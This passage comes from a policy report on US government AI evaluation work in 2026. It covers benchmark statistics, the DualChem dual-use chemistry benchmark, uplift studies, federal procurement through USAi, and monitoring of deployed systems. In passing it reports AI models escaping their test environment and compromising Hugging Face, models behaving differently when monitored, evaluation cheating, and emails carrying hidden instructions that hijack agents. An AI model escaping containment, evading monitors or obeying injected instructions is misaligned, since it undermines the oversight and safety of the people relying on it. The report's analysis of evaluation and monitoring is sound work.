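Finally, when the company analyzes and reports the results, it should estimate the uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average, and limit its claims to what the test supports. If the model answered 90% of simulated emails correctly, for example, the company could report that figure for those emails but shouldn't promise that 90% of real customers would get a correct answer. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. CAISI's own reports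 follow some of this advice, for instance by giving standard errors.

The comment period ended on 31 March. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the center's publications still had no final version, but it included a new draft on measuring uplift.

### What a benchmark score estimates

In NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, Keller and colleagues argue that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, including its assumptions, because a single percentage can be read as the answer to two different questions.

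Benchmark accuracy is how well an AI model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included. The best estimate of both may be 80%, but the uncertainty is different.

Suppose a model always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, always fails 10, and is right half the time on the remaining 20. On average it gets 10 of those 20 right, so its expected score is 80%.

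If only these 100 questions matter, all the variation in the result comes from the 20 uncertain ones. Each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number of correct answers, so the total variance is 5. The standard error of one run is √5, about 2.2 questions or 2.2 percentage points.

If the questions are meant to represent a wider set, the score also depends on which ones were chosen. Another 100 might include more that the model always fails. The model has an 80% chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, so the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

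Repeating the test ten times cuts the standard error for these 100 questions from 2.2 points to 0.7, but for the wider set only from 4 to about 3.4. Even a thousand runs wouldn't bring the wider set's standard error below 3.3, because they would all use the same questions. An evaluator who can collect 1,000 answers would do far better to ask 1,000 different questions once each, which would give a standard error of about 1.3 points.

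This affects how to read a ranking. Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same 100 questions and also has 20 that it gets right half the time. After ten runs of each model, the four-point lead would be about four times its standard error, so the second model would almost certainly be better on this benchmark. But if the evaluator treated the two results as independent, the standard error of the lead on the wider set of questions would be about 4.5 points, and the lead could easily be due to the choice of questions. Comparing the models question by question could reduce that uncertainty, since both took the same test. NIST's *New Report* confirms that pairs of real models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

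Many evaluators use only the simple formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. In the example, it gives 4 points, which is right for the wider set but too large for the 100 questions alone.

The distinction also applies to the very small standard error CAISI gave for GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. That figure may be reasonable for the 41 browser flaws in the benchmark, but not for browser flaws in general.

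### The case for a statistical model

Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not among AI evaluators. A simple version uses abilities and difficulties in the same way as CAISI's capability score, and assumes the difficulties follow a distribution, such as a bell curve. Generalized accuracy is then the average chance of success across that distribution.

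They tried this on results from 22 leading models and three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but often had less uncertainty. The method also showed differences that don't appear in an average. In BIG-Bench Hard, a broad test of reasoning, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about small tables and a set about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent when repeating the same table question than the same logic question, but their results varied more between different table questions than between different logic questions.

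The difficulty estimates can also reveal bad questions. In GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, chemistry was particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels correlated only weakly with how hard the questions were for AI. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or some of the labels were wrong.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. If the difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, the narrower interval may be misleading. The statistical model gives evaluators some ways to check this, and Keller and colleagues claim the advantage only when the model fits the data well.

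A harder problem is deciding what counts as a similar question. Benchmark writers rarely draw questions at random from a larger collection. They choose ones that are interesting, difficult or easy to score. The calculation can estimate uncertainty about other questions like those, but not about the questions a hospital's patients would ask. It also doesn't correct for contamination or cheating. If a model remembers a tenth of the answers, its score will be inflated no matter how precisely it is estimated.

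This is a reason for evaluators to state their assumptions, as Keller and colleagues want, rather than abandon the method. If an evaluator writes down what kind of work the questions represent, a buyer can at least dispute that claim.

### Would repeated trials make the guidance better?

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, but some organizations released their own. The most detailed is from Princeton researchers, who praise the draft's structure but think it pays too little attention to reliability. Their main complaint is that an average score doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably.

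Two agents could each score 80% on a test of 100 tasks, even if one always succeeds on the same 80 and fails on the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task. Running the test once wouldn't distinguish them. A company could give a person the 20 tasks that the first agent can't do, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models, running each task five times. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a compromise between cost and uncertainty.

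Princeton is right about agents that will work unsupervised, but the cost is an obstacle. An average ExploitBench attempt with Mythos Preview cost $204, so one run through all 41 flaws would cost over $8,000, and five runs about $42,000. The example above suggests that someone who wants only an estimate of average ability would get more from spending the money on more questions.

Better statistics may reduce the number of trials needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (November 2026) treats each task as having its own chance of success and estimates how those chances vary across a benchmark. With five trials per task, its method came close to reference results from 80. The method can also estimate how much performance varies with the wording of prompts, another of Princeton's concerns.

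The Princeton researchers also asked for tests of whether agents can recognize when they are likely to fail, and for reports on how serious the failures are. They strongly supported releasing transcripts. Their own transcripts from a simulated customer service test showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, which the final scores would not have revealed.

Other comments focused more on who relies on the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that certifiers and insurers increasingly use evaluations, and asks CAISI to consider readers without technical training. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups, welcomes the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asks CAISI to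 expand it.

### Who uses the guidance?

The clearest evidence of use comes from other governments' evaluators. In November 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, it founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network has ten members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union. In February 2026 it published points of agreement on automated evaluations. These reflect many of CAISI's efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

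The network's July best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for problems specific to agents, such as how to set up the agents' software and test environment. It also refers them to work by METR and the Princeton researchers. This shows that specialists find the AI 800-2 draft useful even before it is final. But CAISI founded the network and helped shape its conclusions, so the reference is weak evidence of independent adoption. It also doesn't show that any developer has changed its tests because of the draft.

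CAISI's work on cheating has led it to cooperate with other evaluators on tools for reviewing transcripts. According to NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI contributed to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and others on how to build and check these tools. It also advised on the features of Inspect Scout, an open-source tool built by the British institute and Meridian Labs. The institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that average success rates can hide important details. But its tests produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages, and evaluators with that much to read have good reason to adopt such tools even if the guidance is never finalized.

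### NIST's separate testing platform

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has a testing program separate from CAISI's, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which launched in July 2026 (NIST, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*). CAISI concentrates on national security, agents and competition with China, while AITE is meant to test models on a wide range of practical and scientific tasks.

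Outside organizations can give AITE a private dataset and a task, or submit a model for testing. NIST doesn't show the data to model developers, which protects the test from contamination. It plans to publish each eligible model's name and scores, along with the uncertainty in those scores, according to the road map, NIST (2026). CAISI discloses much less about its tests of American models, although participation in both programs is voluntary.

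AITE began with three tests and results from one model. In the tests, models analyze images or video in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST intends to expand to hundreds of tests in four phases, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organizations take part. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a published score is not an endorsement.

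PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connected AITE's launch with reports that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face. Those reports had renewed calls for better testing. AITE's hidden data addresses the older problem of models that have already seen the questions, but it would not prevent such an escape. AITE's first tasks also give a model far less opportunity to cheat than an agent has with a command line and an internet connection.

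## Chemistry questions and the measurement of uplift

On 28 October 2026, the data and evaluation company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. It is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI. A month later, CAISI published draft guidance on the related problem of measuring uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than without it.

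### Who chose chemistry, and who did the work

Scale and CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced their cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in February 2025. A CRADA lets a government laboratory and a private partner do research together. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and expertise, but federal law bars it from giving the partner money under the agreement, so Scale presumably paid for its own share of the work.

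FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how Scale and the government divided the work, based on an interview with Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy. The idea came from the company's early contacts with the institute. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The government contributed knowledge of the risks and the ability to bring people together, while Scale had the staff and experience to build a good test.

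According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), CAISI and other government specialists informed the benchmark's scope and question categories. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, then wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked each one. The public results come from Scale, the company that tested the models.

### Questions with two possible uses

DualChem has 600 questions on laboratory work, including designing molecules, synthesizing and purifying them, and managing information. None mentions a harmful purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that a typical question might be about how to synthesize a protein, because the same process can make a useful material or a dangerous one.

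CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 usually refused hacking requests that stated a criminal purpose, but not hacking tasks that didn't mention one. A student, an industrial chemist and a poisoner could all ask DualChem's questions in the same words, so the wording doesn't show the asker's purpose.

Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The average is hard to interpret because it depends on how many weak models Scale included. The best score is more useful, since a malicious person would probably choose one of the best models. With 600 questions, that score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so DualChem can distinguish good models from average ones but not models a point or two apart.

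The test also leaves room for better models to score higher, unlike many older tests of dangerous knowledge. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed biology benchmarks with item response theory, the method behind CAISI's capability score. It found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

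Scale also found that models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use and gave a substantive answer anyway. The models did not follow the pattern Sehwag had expected, which was to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more often in the opposite case.

The models weren't necessarily wrong to answer. Most people who ask how to purify a compound have a legitimate reason, and a model that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to chemists. The models' poor ability to identify dangerous questions is more worrying. When Scale asked them to rate the severity of scenarios that experts had already labeled, their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'. A model that refused every question it rated as severe would therefore turn away many honest chemists and still answer some of the most dangerous questions.

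Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough. A developer could also check who its users are, or look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, since a single ambiguous question reveals little. Neither measure would help with an open-weight model that someone runs privately.

### Why a correct answer is not uplift

Suppose a model can answer every question in a chemistry textbook. A student who already owns the textbook would save some time by using the model but might not be able to do anything new. The model's accuracy on these questions is 100%, but its uplift for this student is small, because uplift depends on what a person could already do without the model.

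The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, applies the same reasoning to dangerous abilities. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that testers need to ask what risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. It says they should specify the attacker, the harm, and the obstacle the model removes, then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. CSIS compares this to the "marginal-risk" approach in NIST's guidelines on managing misuse.

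Accuracy can also overstate a model's usefulness when a project needs several correct answers. A model that gets each answer right 67% of the time would get ten out of ten right in only about 2% of cases (0.67^10 ≈ 0.018). This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody notices them. In practice, people often notice when a step fails and can ask again. How much that helps depends on their ability to recognize a bad answer, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

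Accuracy can also understate a model's usefulness. An incomplete answer may score zero and still point a person to the right method.

Scale did measure some uplift directly. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks alone and about 48% with help from a model. The gain is substantial, but 48% is slightly below the average model's own score of 50% and far below the best model's 67%. If the participants had a leading model and faced similar questions, many would have done better by copying its answers. But Scale's announcement doesn't identify the model they used, so they may have had a weaker one.

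The announcement also leaves out the number of participants and whether those working without a model could search the internet. The second omission matters more because, if they had to rely on memory, a search engine might have produced much of the same gain. The result applies to chemistry graduates, but Sehwag told FedScoop that Scale wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. Novices might gain more from a model because they have more to learn, or less because they need to know some chemistry to ask the right questions.

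### A small example

A study of uplift needs a task, a treatment group of people who have the model, a similar control group who don't, and a measure of success chosen in advance.

Suppose 100 chemistry graduates try to work out why a school's crystal-growing experiment keeps failing. A computer assigns them to groups at random, which makes it unlikely that most of the best chemists end up on one side. If people could choose, the more enthusiastic ones might all pick the model, and the study couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of enthusiasm. Both groups have two hours and an internet connection. Graders who don't know which group an answer comes from then mark it right or wrong. With success rates like those Scale reported, the results would be:

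| Group | People | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (internet only) | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Treatment (internet and a model) | 50 | 24 | 48% |

The uplift is 16 percentage points. The same result could appear in a headline as a 50% increase in success or a near doubling of the odds. All three are correct, so a report should always include the two success rates.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 50 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 50), or about 9.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +35 points. Although 50% more people succeeded with the model, the study can't rule out that the model made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between about 7 and 25 points, which would be clear evidence of uplift.

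Asking each person more questions is cheaper than finding more people, but an extra answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from someone new. Someone who is good at chemistry will tend to get many questions right, so one person's answers are correlated. If ten people answer 60 questions each, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the 600 answers contain only as much information as about 87 independent ones (600 / (1 + 59 × 0.1)).

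An average can also hide large gains by a few people, the result that matters most to a security agency. The 16 points might come from a model that helps nearly everyone a little, or from one that helps a few people a lot and the rest not at all. If one successful person is enough to cause a disaster, those few people would matter more than the average.

### What larger studies have found

The most comparable published work also involves Scale, which carried out the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The biology tasks needed only a computer, and participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest ones.

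Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio alone doesn't show how competent they became, because it could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. Their competence is easier to judge against experts using only the internet, whom they outscored on three of the four benchmarks the experts had taken.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which fits the pattern in DualChem's figures. The novices may have overruled good advice or asked poor questions. The result also means that uplift depends partly on the users, and could grow as people learn to use the same model. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

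Hands-on work can give a very different result. In 2025, a trial by Active Site found no clear uplift for novices who did biology in a real laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Another popular explanation for the trial's result was that laboratory work depends on practical skills that text can't teach.

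The reanalysis weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, that practical skill was the only obstacle. If it had been, better models would have made little difference, but developers can fix wrong advice. The reanalysis doesn't show that novices would succeed today, because accurate advice, like a high score on DualChem, isn't the same as uplift. Finding out whether they would succeed would take a new trial, and the models might be out of date again by the time it ended.

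These studies also show why a chemistry benchmark can't replace a chemistry trial. The questions in DualChem come from laboratory work, but people answer them on a screen. The gain from 32% to 48% is evidence of what chemistry graduates can work out with a model's help, but the gain may be different when they have to handle equipment.

### Draft guidance on uplift

CAISI published its draft, NIST SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026. "SI" in the title means AI. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, a period of 90 days, compared with 60 for the draft on automated benchmarks.

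The draft extends CAISI's measurement advice beyond AI 800-2, which NIST limited to automated benchmarks. Uplift studies need separate advice because they depend on people, whose abilities vary and who learn, get tired and break rules.

The most basic choice in writing common practices for measuring uplift is how to define it. Some researchers count any improvement in human performance, such as finishing a programming task sooner. Others reserve the term for help with causing serious harm, particularly with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The narrow definition fits CAISI's national security work, while the broad one would make the guidance useful to a hospital or school deciding whether an AI tool is worth buying. The experimental method is the same for both.

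A definition of uplift also has to specify what the control group may use. FedScoop describes uplift as the help a model provides beyond the user's existing knowledge, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared models with the internet. The second comparison is better for judging a new risk, but it is getting harder to make. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group with ordinary internet access may use a model unintentionally. Researchers could block those answers, but the control group would then have worse search tools than people normally have.

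For safety reasons, researchers can't ask volunteers to make a chemical weapon to see whether a model helps. They can test only some of the steps or use a harmless task that needs similar skills, but nobody can safely check whether the harmless task is as hard as the dangerous one. Researchers also have to decide how much to publish, since a detailed account of where a model helped most would be useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

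As in CAISI's other tests, the result also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. Some developers already give CAISI versions without safeguards, so it is unusually well placed to measure the uplift a skilled attacker could get. However, it would have to control carefully what participants learned.

CAISI can draw on much earlier work. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on randomized trials of AI and found methodological problems at every stage, from planning to the use of the results. The emerging solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks, and test systems that record each version. Standard tasks would make it easier to compare studies from different years, and version records would show whether the model or its software had changed during a trial.

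*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes into more detail, with five principles and 33 guidelines taken from fields such as medicine, economics and psychology. It particularly emphasizes transparency and letting others repeat and verify a study. Those aims are hard to reconcile with keeping dangerous tasks secret. One compromise would be to publish a study's plan, number of participants and success rates, but show the tasks only to trusted reviewers.

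The time and number of people needed will limit how often anyone follows such advice. A laboratory can run DualChem on a new model quickly, but a trial with several hundred people takes months and needs a new group each time. A sensible tester might use benchmarks to screen every new model and run a trial only after a large rise in scores. That would work only if models with high scores usually also give high uplift, which trials would have to establish first.

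### A partner that sells evaluations

Working with Scale gives CAISI, a small office, expertise that it would have needed a long time to assemble itself, and chemistry is only one of the subjects CAISI covers. Scale could recruit chemists to write and check 600 questions and then test more than 30 models on them. Its biology study with SecureBio also shows that it knows how to compare people working with and without a model.

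But Scale sells evaluations to governments and companies, so it benefits when they think they need more. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build tests like DualChem "over and over again across any domains" the government cares about. Scale also sells training data to model developers and may be testing some of their models. Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025.

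Another concern is that the questions are commercially valuable, because a developer that obtained them could raise its score. Fenkell stressed that Scale had kept them private, and Scale has a strong incentive to protect them, since a leak would ruin both the benchmark and the company's reputation. Still, a company that prepares some models for tests and writes the tests for others needs to keep the two businesses strictly separate, and buyers would want to know that someone outside the company had checked this.

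There is no sign that these interests distorted DualChem's results. Developers who buy from Scale are unlikely to have welcomed the finding that models answer questions they recognize as risky. Interpreting the results requires more caution. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking what an evaluation actually measured and which claims that supports. Sehwag describes an average of about 50% as "high performance", but without a passing mark or a score for expert chemists, it could equally be called mediocre. The results support the claim that leading models have a lot of relevant chemistry knowledge, but they don't establish how much easier it has become to hurt someone.

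Fenkell accepts that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions. CAISI could do the analysis publicly by running DualChem itself on a few models and publishing the scores. It has checked developers' claims about Chinese models this way, and it should check a partner's claims the same way.

NIST reports that CAISI has also signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for analyzing data without giving the analyst a copy. Such software could in principle let CAISI test a company's model while keeping the questions secret from the company and the model secret from CAISI.

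The two agreements could complement each other, because Scale supplies the questions and technology like OpenMined's could reduce the need to trust whoever holds them. A nonprofit also has interests, since it needs grants and wants people to adopt its software. But anyone can inspect open-source code, while showing DualChem's hidden questions to outsiders would make them less useful as a test.

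## Testing AI models for federal buyers

Federal agencies must choose AI models and answer for the results, so they could use CAISI's tests more directly than most readers. On 18 March 2026, CAISI announced a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The memorandum concerns USAi, a platform where agencies try out and use AI models.

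### What CAISI agreed to supply

GSA announced that CAISI would give it tools and guidance on methods to help it evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal work. GSA and NIST would also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also lists tools for measuring how well a system performs once an agency is using it.

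Neither announcement commits CAISI to judging particular models. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will select the benchmarks and conduct the hands-on tests, which would give buyers a CAISI result to cite. According to GSA, CAISI will only help GSA do these things. GSA's account is more likely to be right because GSA signed the memorandum. GSA's account also fits the AI Action Plan, which calls for CAISI to publish resources that agencies can use to run their own evaluations.

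GSA had earlier planned more ambitious testing. In September 2025, its chief AI officer wrote in *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) that GSA was preparing joint evaluations with the AI Safety Institute (CAISI's old name) and the red-teaming program of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The plan was to test leading models for robustness, bias and resistance to attack, and to let USAi's users build these government-wide safety tests into their own work. The March announcements mention neither CISA nor a government-wide test.

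### What USAi offers

GSA launched the USAi platform in August 2025. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) describes its three parts: a chatbot that offers employees a choice of models, a way for an agency's own software to send requests to the same models, and a console where the agency controls access, tracks costs and compares models. The agency can compare models using standard tests or tests it has written. More than 20 agencies had received the platform by December 2025.

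USAi's *Accelerating trusted SI adoption across government* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the companies whose models agencies can connect to their software. CAISI's published comparisons offer little help in choosing among these models because they mostly cover Chinese ones. The announcements don't mention whether CAISI may share its unpublished results on American models with GSA, so federal buyers may not have access to the most relevant evidence the government holds.

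USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging for it (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). In late November, GSA still described the price on its *Buy SI* page only as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". On the same page, it offered Google's Gemini for $0.47 per agency and xAI's Grok for $0.42, both until early 2027. An agency short of money might buy one of these models for less than a dollar and skip USAi, the platform where it could have compared them. It could still test the model in a small pilot, which GSA recommends, but it would have to organize the pilot itself.

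### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a benefits agency receives 5,000 emails a week from applicants. It wants an AI agent to read each email, look up the applicant's file and draft a reply for an employee to send.

The agency first defines the task and decides whether the use is "high-impact", which roughly means the AI's output will strongly influence decisions about people's rights, benefits or safety. An agent that only answers questions about office hours probably wouldn't qualify, but one whose drafts tell people whether they can get money might. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* says high-impact uses require testing and an impact assessment before deployment. The White House budget office's purchasing memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), makes agencies responsible for buying effective and trustworthy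 AI. The announcements give CAISI no role in this step.

The agency then compares models in the USAi console. In May 2026, Whitman told MeriTalk that agencies could "look at our evals", meaning GSA's evaluations, to check that a model was safe and suited their purpose (*GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027*, 2026). CAISI could influence the agency's choice because it is supposed to help GSA select and interpret benchmarks. But the two offices haven't announced which benchmarks they chose, whether the console shows which ones came from CAISI, or whether a model needs a minimum score before USAi offers it.

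Next, the agency tries the two most promising models on its own work, perhaps on 200 old emails for which experienced staff have approved replies. CAISI's guidelines and checklists would probably be most useful here. They could help the agency decide how many emails it needs, how to score the drafts, and whether to hide a malicious instruction in some emails to test for hijacking. The announcements show that CAISI and GSA intend to produce this material, but they don't give a date, require agencies to use it, or set a standard that a model must meet.

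The system also needs security approval. A program called FedRAMP reviews the security of cloud services for the whole government, and each agency then grants its own "authority to operate". Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, claims that USAi saves agencies months of this process, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026). Security approval covers things like encryption and access to data, so a service could pass and still draft bad replies. The announcements don't give CAISI a role in security approval.

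JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that agencies must include contract terms on testing before the award and on validating performance. GSA has also written a contract clause for AI purchases that takes effect on 19 October 2026, although contracting officers could use it earlier. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and suspend the model's use at any time.

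CAISI can't attach consequences to its tests alone, but under this clause the government could stop using a model that failed one. The government doesn't need evidence from CAISI to suspend use, however, and Will doesn't mention any role for the center when describing the clause.

Finally, somebody has to approve the system for use. The approval process varies between agencies. At GSA, a committee reviews every proposed use of AI, and a board of senior officials approves the high-impact ones. The board requires an independent evaluation plan and results from real-world tests. A test designed with CAISI's help could be part of that evidence, but the officials would make the decision.

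Another Commerce Department office may become involved. The National AI Center opened in San Francisco in March 2026 to help American companies sell AI abroad. In *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*, Smith (2026) reports that the center now wants to introduce companies to federal agencies and work with GSA on evaluating their products. Smith doesn't mention CAISI. An office that promotes companies' products is a poor choice to assess them for buyers, and agencies could get two sets of advice from the same department.

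### Why a good benchmark score isn't enough

A benchmark score measures how a model performs under the tester's conditions, but the benefits agency is buying a system in which the model is only one part.

The system's data may matter more than the choice of model. Suppose the model drafts a correct reply 95% of the time when it has the right page of the applicant's file, but never without it. If the search software finds that page for 80% of emails, the system is right 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.80). Switching to a model that is right 98% of the time when it has the page would raise this to about 78%. Keeping the original model and improving the search to find the page for 95% of emails would raise it to about 90%.

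The agent's tools affect how much harm a hijacking can do. If the agent can only write drafts, an employee may notice the strange reply and delete it. If it can also send email, the same attack could leak applicants' records, even though the model's attack success rate might be identical.

Configuration can change a model's score, as the formatting prompt did for GLM-5.2 in mathematics. The benefits agency will write its own instructions and may add its own filters, and it cannot learn from published scores how well the model works with those.

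Later updates to a model can make even a good local test out of date. GSA's contract clause requires contractors to report, within seven days, material changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or make answers less accurate. The benefits agency could process another 5,000 emails in that time. A contractor may also not realize that an update has made the model worse at this task, especially if the contractor's own benchmark scores have gone up.

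Palmer argues that a shared platform keeps agencies from solving the same problems "over and over and over again". This is a good argument for centrally testing a model's general abilities and resistance to attack. It is a much weaker argument for centrally testing the search software, tools and instructions, because these differ between agencies.

### What to monitor after the purchase

CAISI's main publication on this subject is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one of them for federal staff, including some from GSA. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring, which the benefits agency could apply like this:

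| Kind of monitoring | What the benefits agency might check | Problems that practitioners or researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether drafts are still correct after a change in the rules | Few reliable sets of correct answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available, and at what cost | Logs scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | Whether employees read the drafts before sending them | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
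| Security | Whether emails from strangers can hijack the agent | Models may behave differently when someone is monitoring them |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows privacy law and other rules | Complicated, changing rules; little tracking of violations of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of applicants get worse answers | Incident reports can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

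Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Human factors could be the most important of the six for the benefits agency, because the agency's main protection against a bad draft is an employee who reads it.

Even simple checks are difficult without correct answers to compare the drafts with. Suppose the agency has employees check 100 randomly chosen drafts a week, and about 5% are wrong. An update then raises the true error rate to 8%. The weekly figure has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a three-point increase could easily be chance. Checking 1,000 drafts would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points and make the change obvious, but at five minutes a draft it would take more than 80 hours a week.

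Other difficulties apply to every kind of monitoring. Participants wanted trusted standards and tools, and complained that it was often unclear what to monitor or how to respond to an anomaly. They found it hard to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to hire qualified staff. Detailed logs make problems easier to find but may expose private information, which would be a serious concern for an agency with thousands of applicants' files. Some employees also use AI on personal accounts, where their employer can't monitor it.

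Suppliers, hosts and customers each have only part of the information. The benefits agency would know which replies were wrong but might not know the supplier had changed the model, while the supplier would know about the change but not its effects. GSA's seven-day rule addresses half of this problem, but it doesn't give the agency a way to learn about failures other agencies have already found in the same model.

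Participants also disagreed or were unsure about basic questions, such as who should do the monitoring, who should fix problems and how often to check. Federal policy refers to continuous monitoring, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

NIST AI 800-4 answers few of these questions. Rao and colleagues present it as a list of problems for others to work on. It doesn't measure how common each problem is, because it relies on notes of what workshop participants chose to mention and on a selection of papers. But it gives a good idea of what CAISI's promised monitoring tools would have to do.

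### What CAISI has delivered

By early December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement, neither GSA nor NIST had publicly released any guideline, checklist or tool that it identified as a product of the memorandum. NIST's list of the center's news and publications includes the memorandum but no later item about GSA or USAi. CAISI's draft on automated benchmarks could help agencies test models, but it came out in January, before the memorandum. NIST AI 800-4 came out in the same month as the memorandum, but CAISI had begun work on it almost a year earlier.

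On its buying page, updated on 25 November, GSA advises agencies to define their needs, test products with a small group, protect their data, consult the responsible officials and control costs. The advice is sensible but very general, and the page doesn't mention CAISI. Neither does USAi's home page, although it advertises model evaluations. In October, Palmer described testing as part of the "boring" work that GSA does for agencies, and FedScoop's report of those remarks doesn't mention CAISI either.

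There is also no public record of an agency accepting or rejecting a model because of CAISI's evidence, though that doesn't prove it has never happened. GSA may already use CAISI's methods in the console, and an agency could have consulted CAISI privately before a purchase. Such help might be valuable, but outsiders can't assess it.

Uncertainty about USAi's future may have slowed the work. When USAi was new, FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025) reported that GSA didn't expect agencies to use it in the long term. In autumn 2026, USAi's *Partnerships* announced that the free trial had ended and that a permanent shared service was "coming soon", at rates GSA had yet to set. Tests are harder to design for a platform when nobody knows which agencies will pay for it. But the promised checklists don't depend on USAi, and an agency buying Gemini for 47 cents could use one now.

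## Money, staff and control of CAISI in 2026

Three people headed CAISI between April and July 2026, soon after it agreed to help GSA. By November, its officials were reportedly answering to the White House as well as the Commerce Department. CAISI had about $15 million to spend that year, a third of which was a loan.

### Three heads in four months

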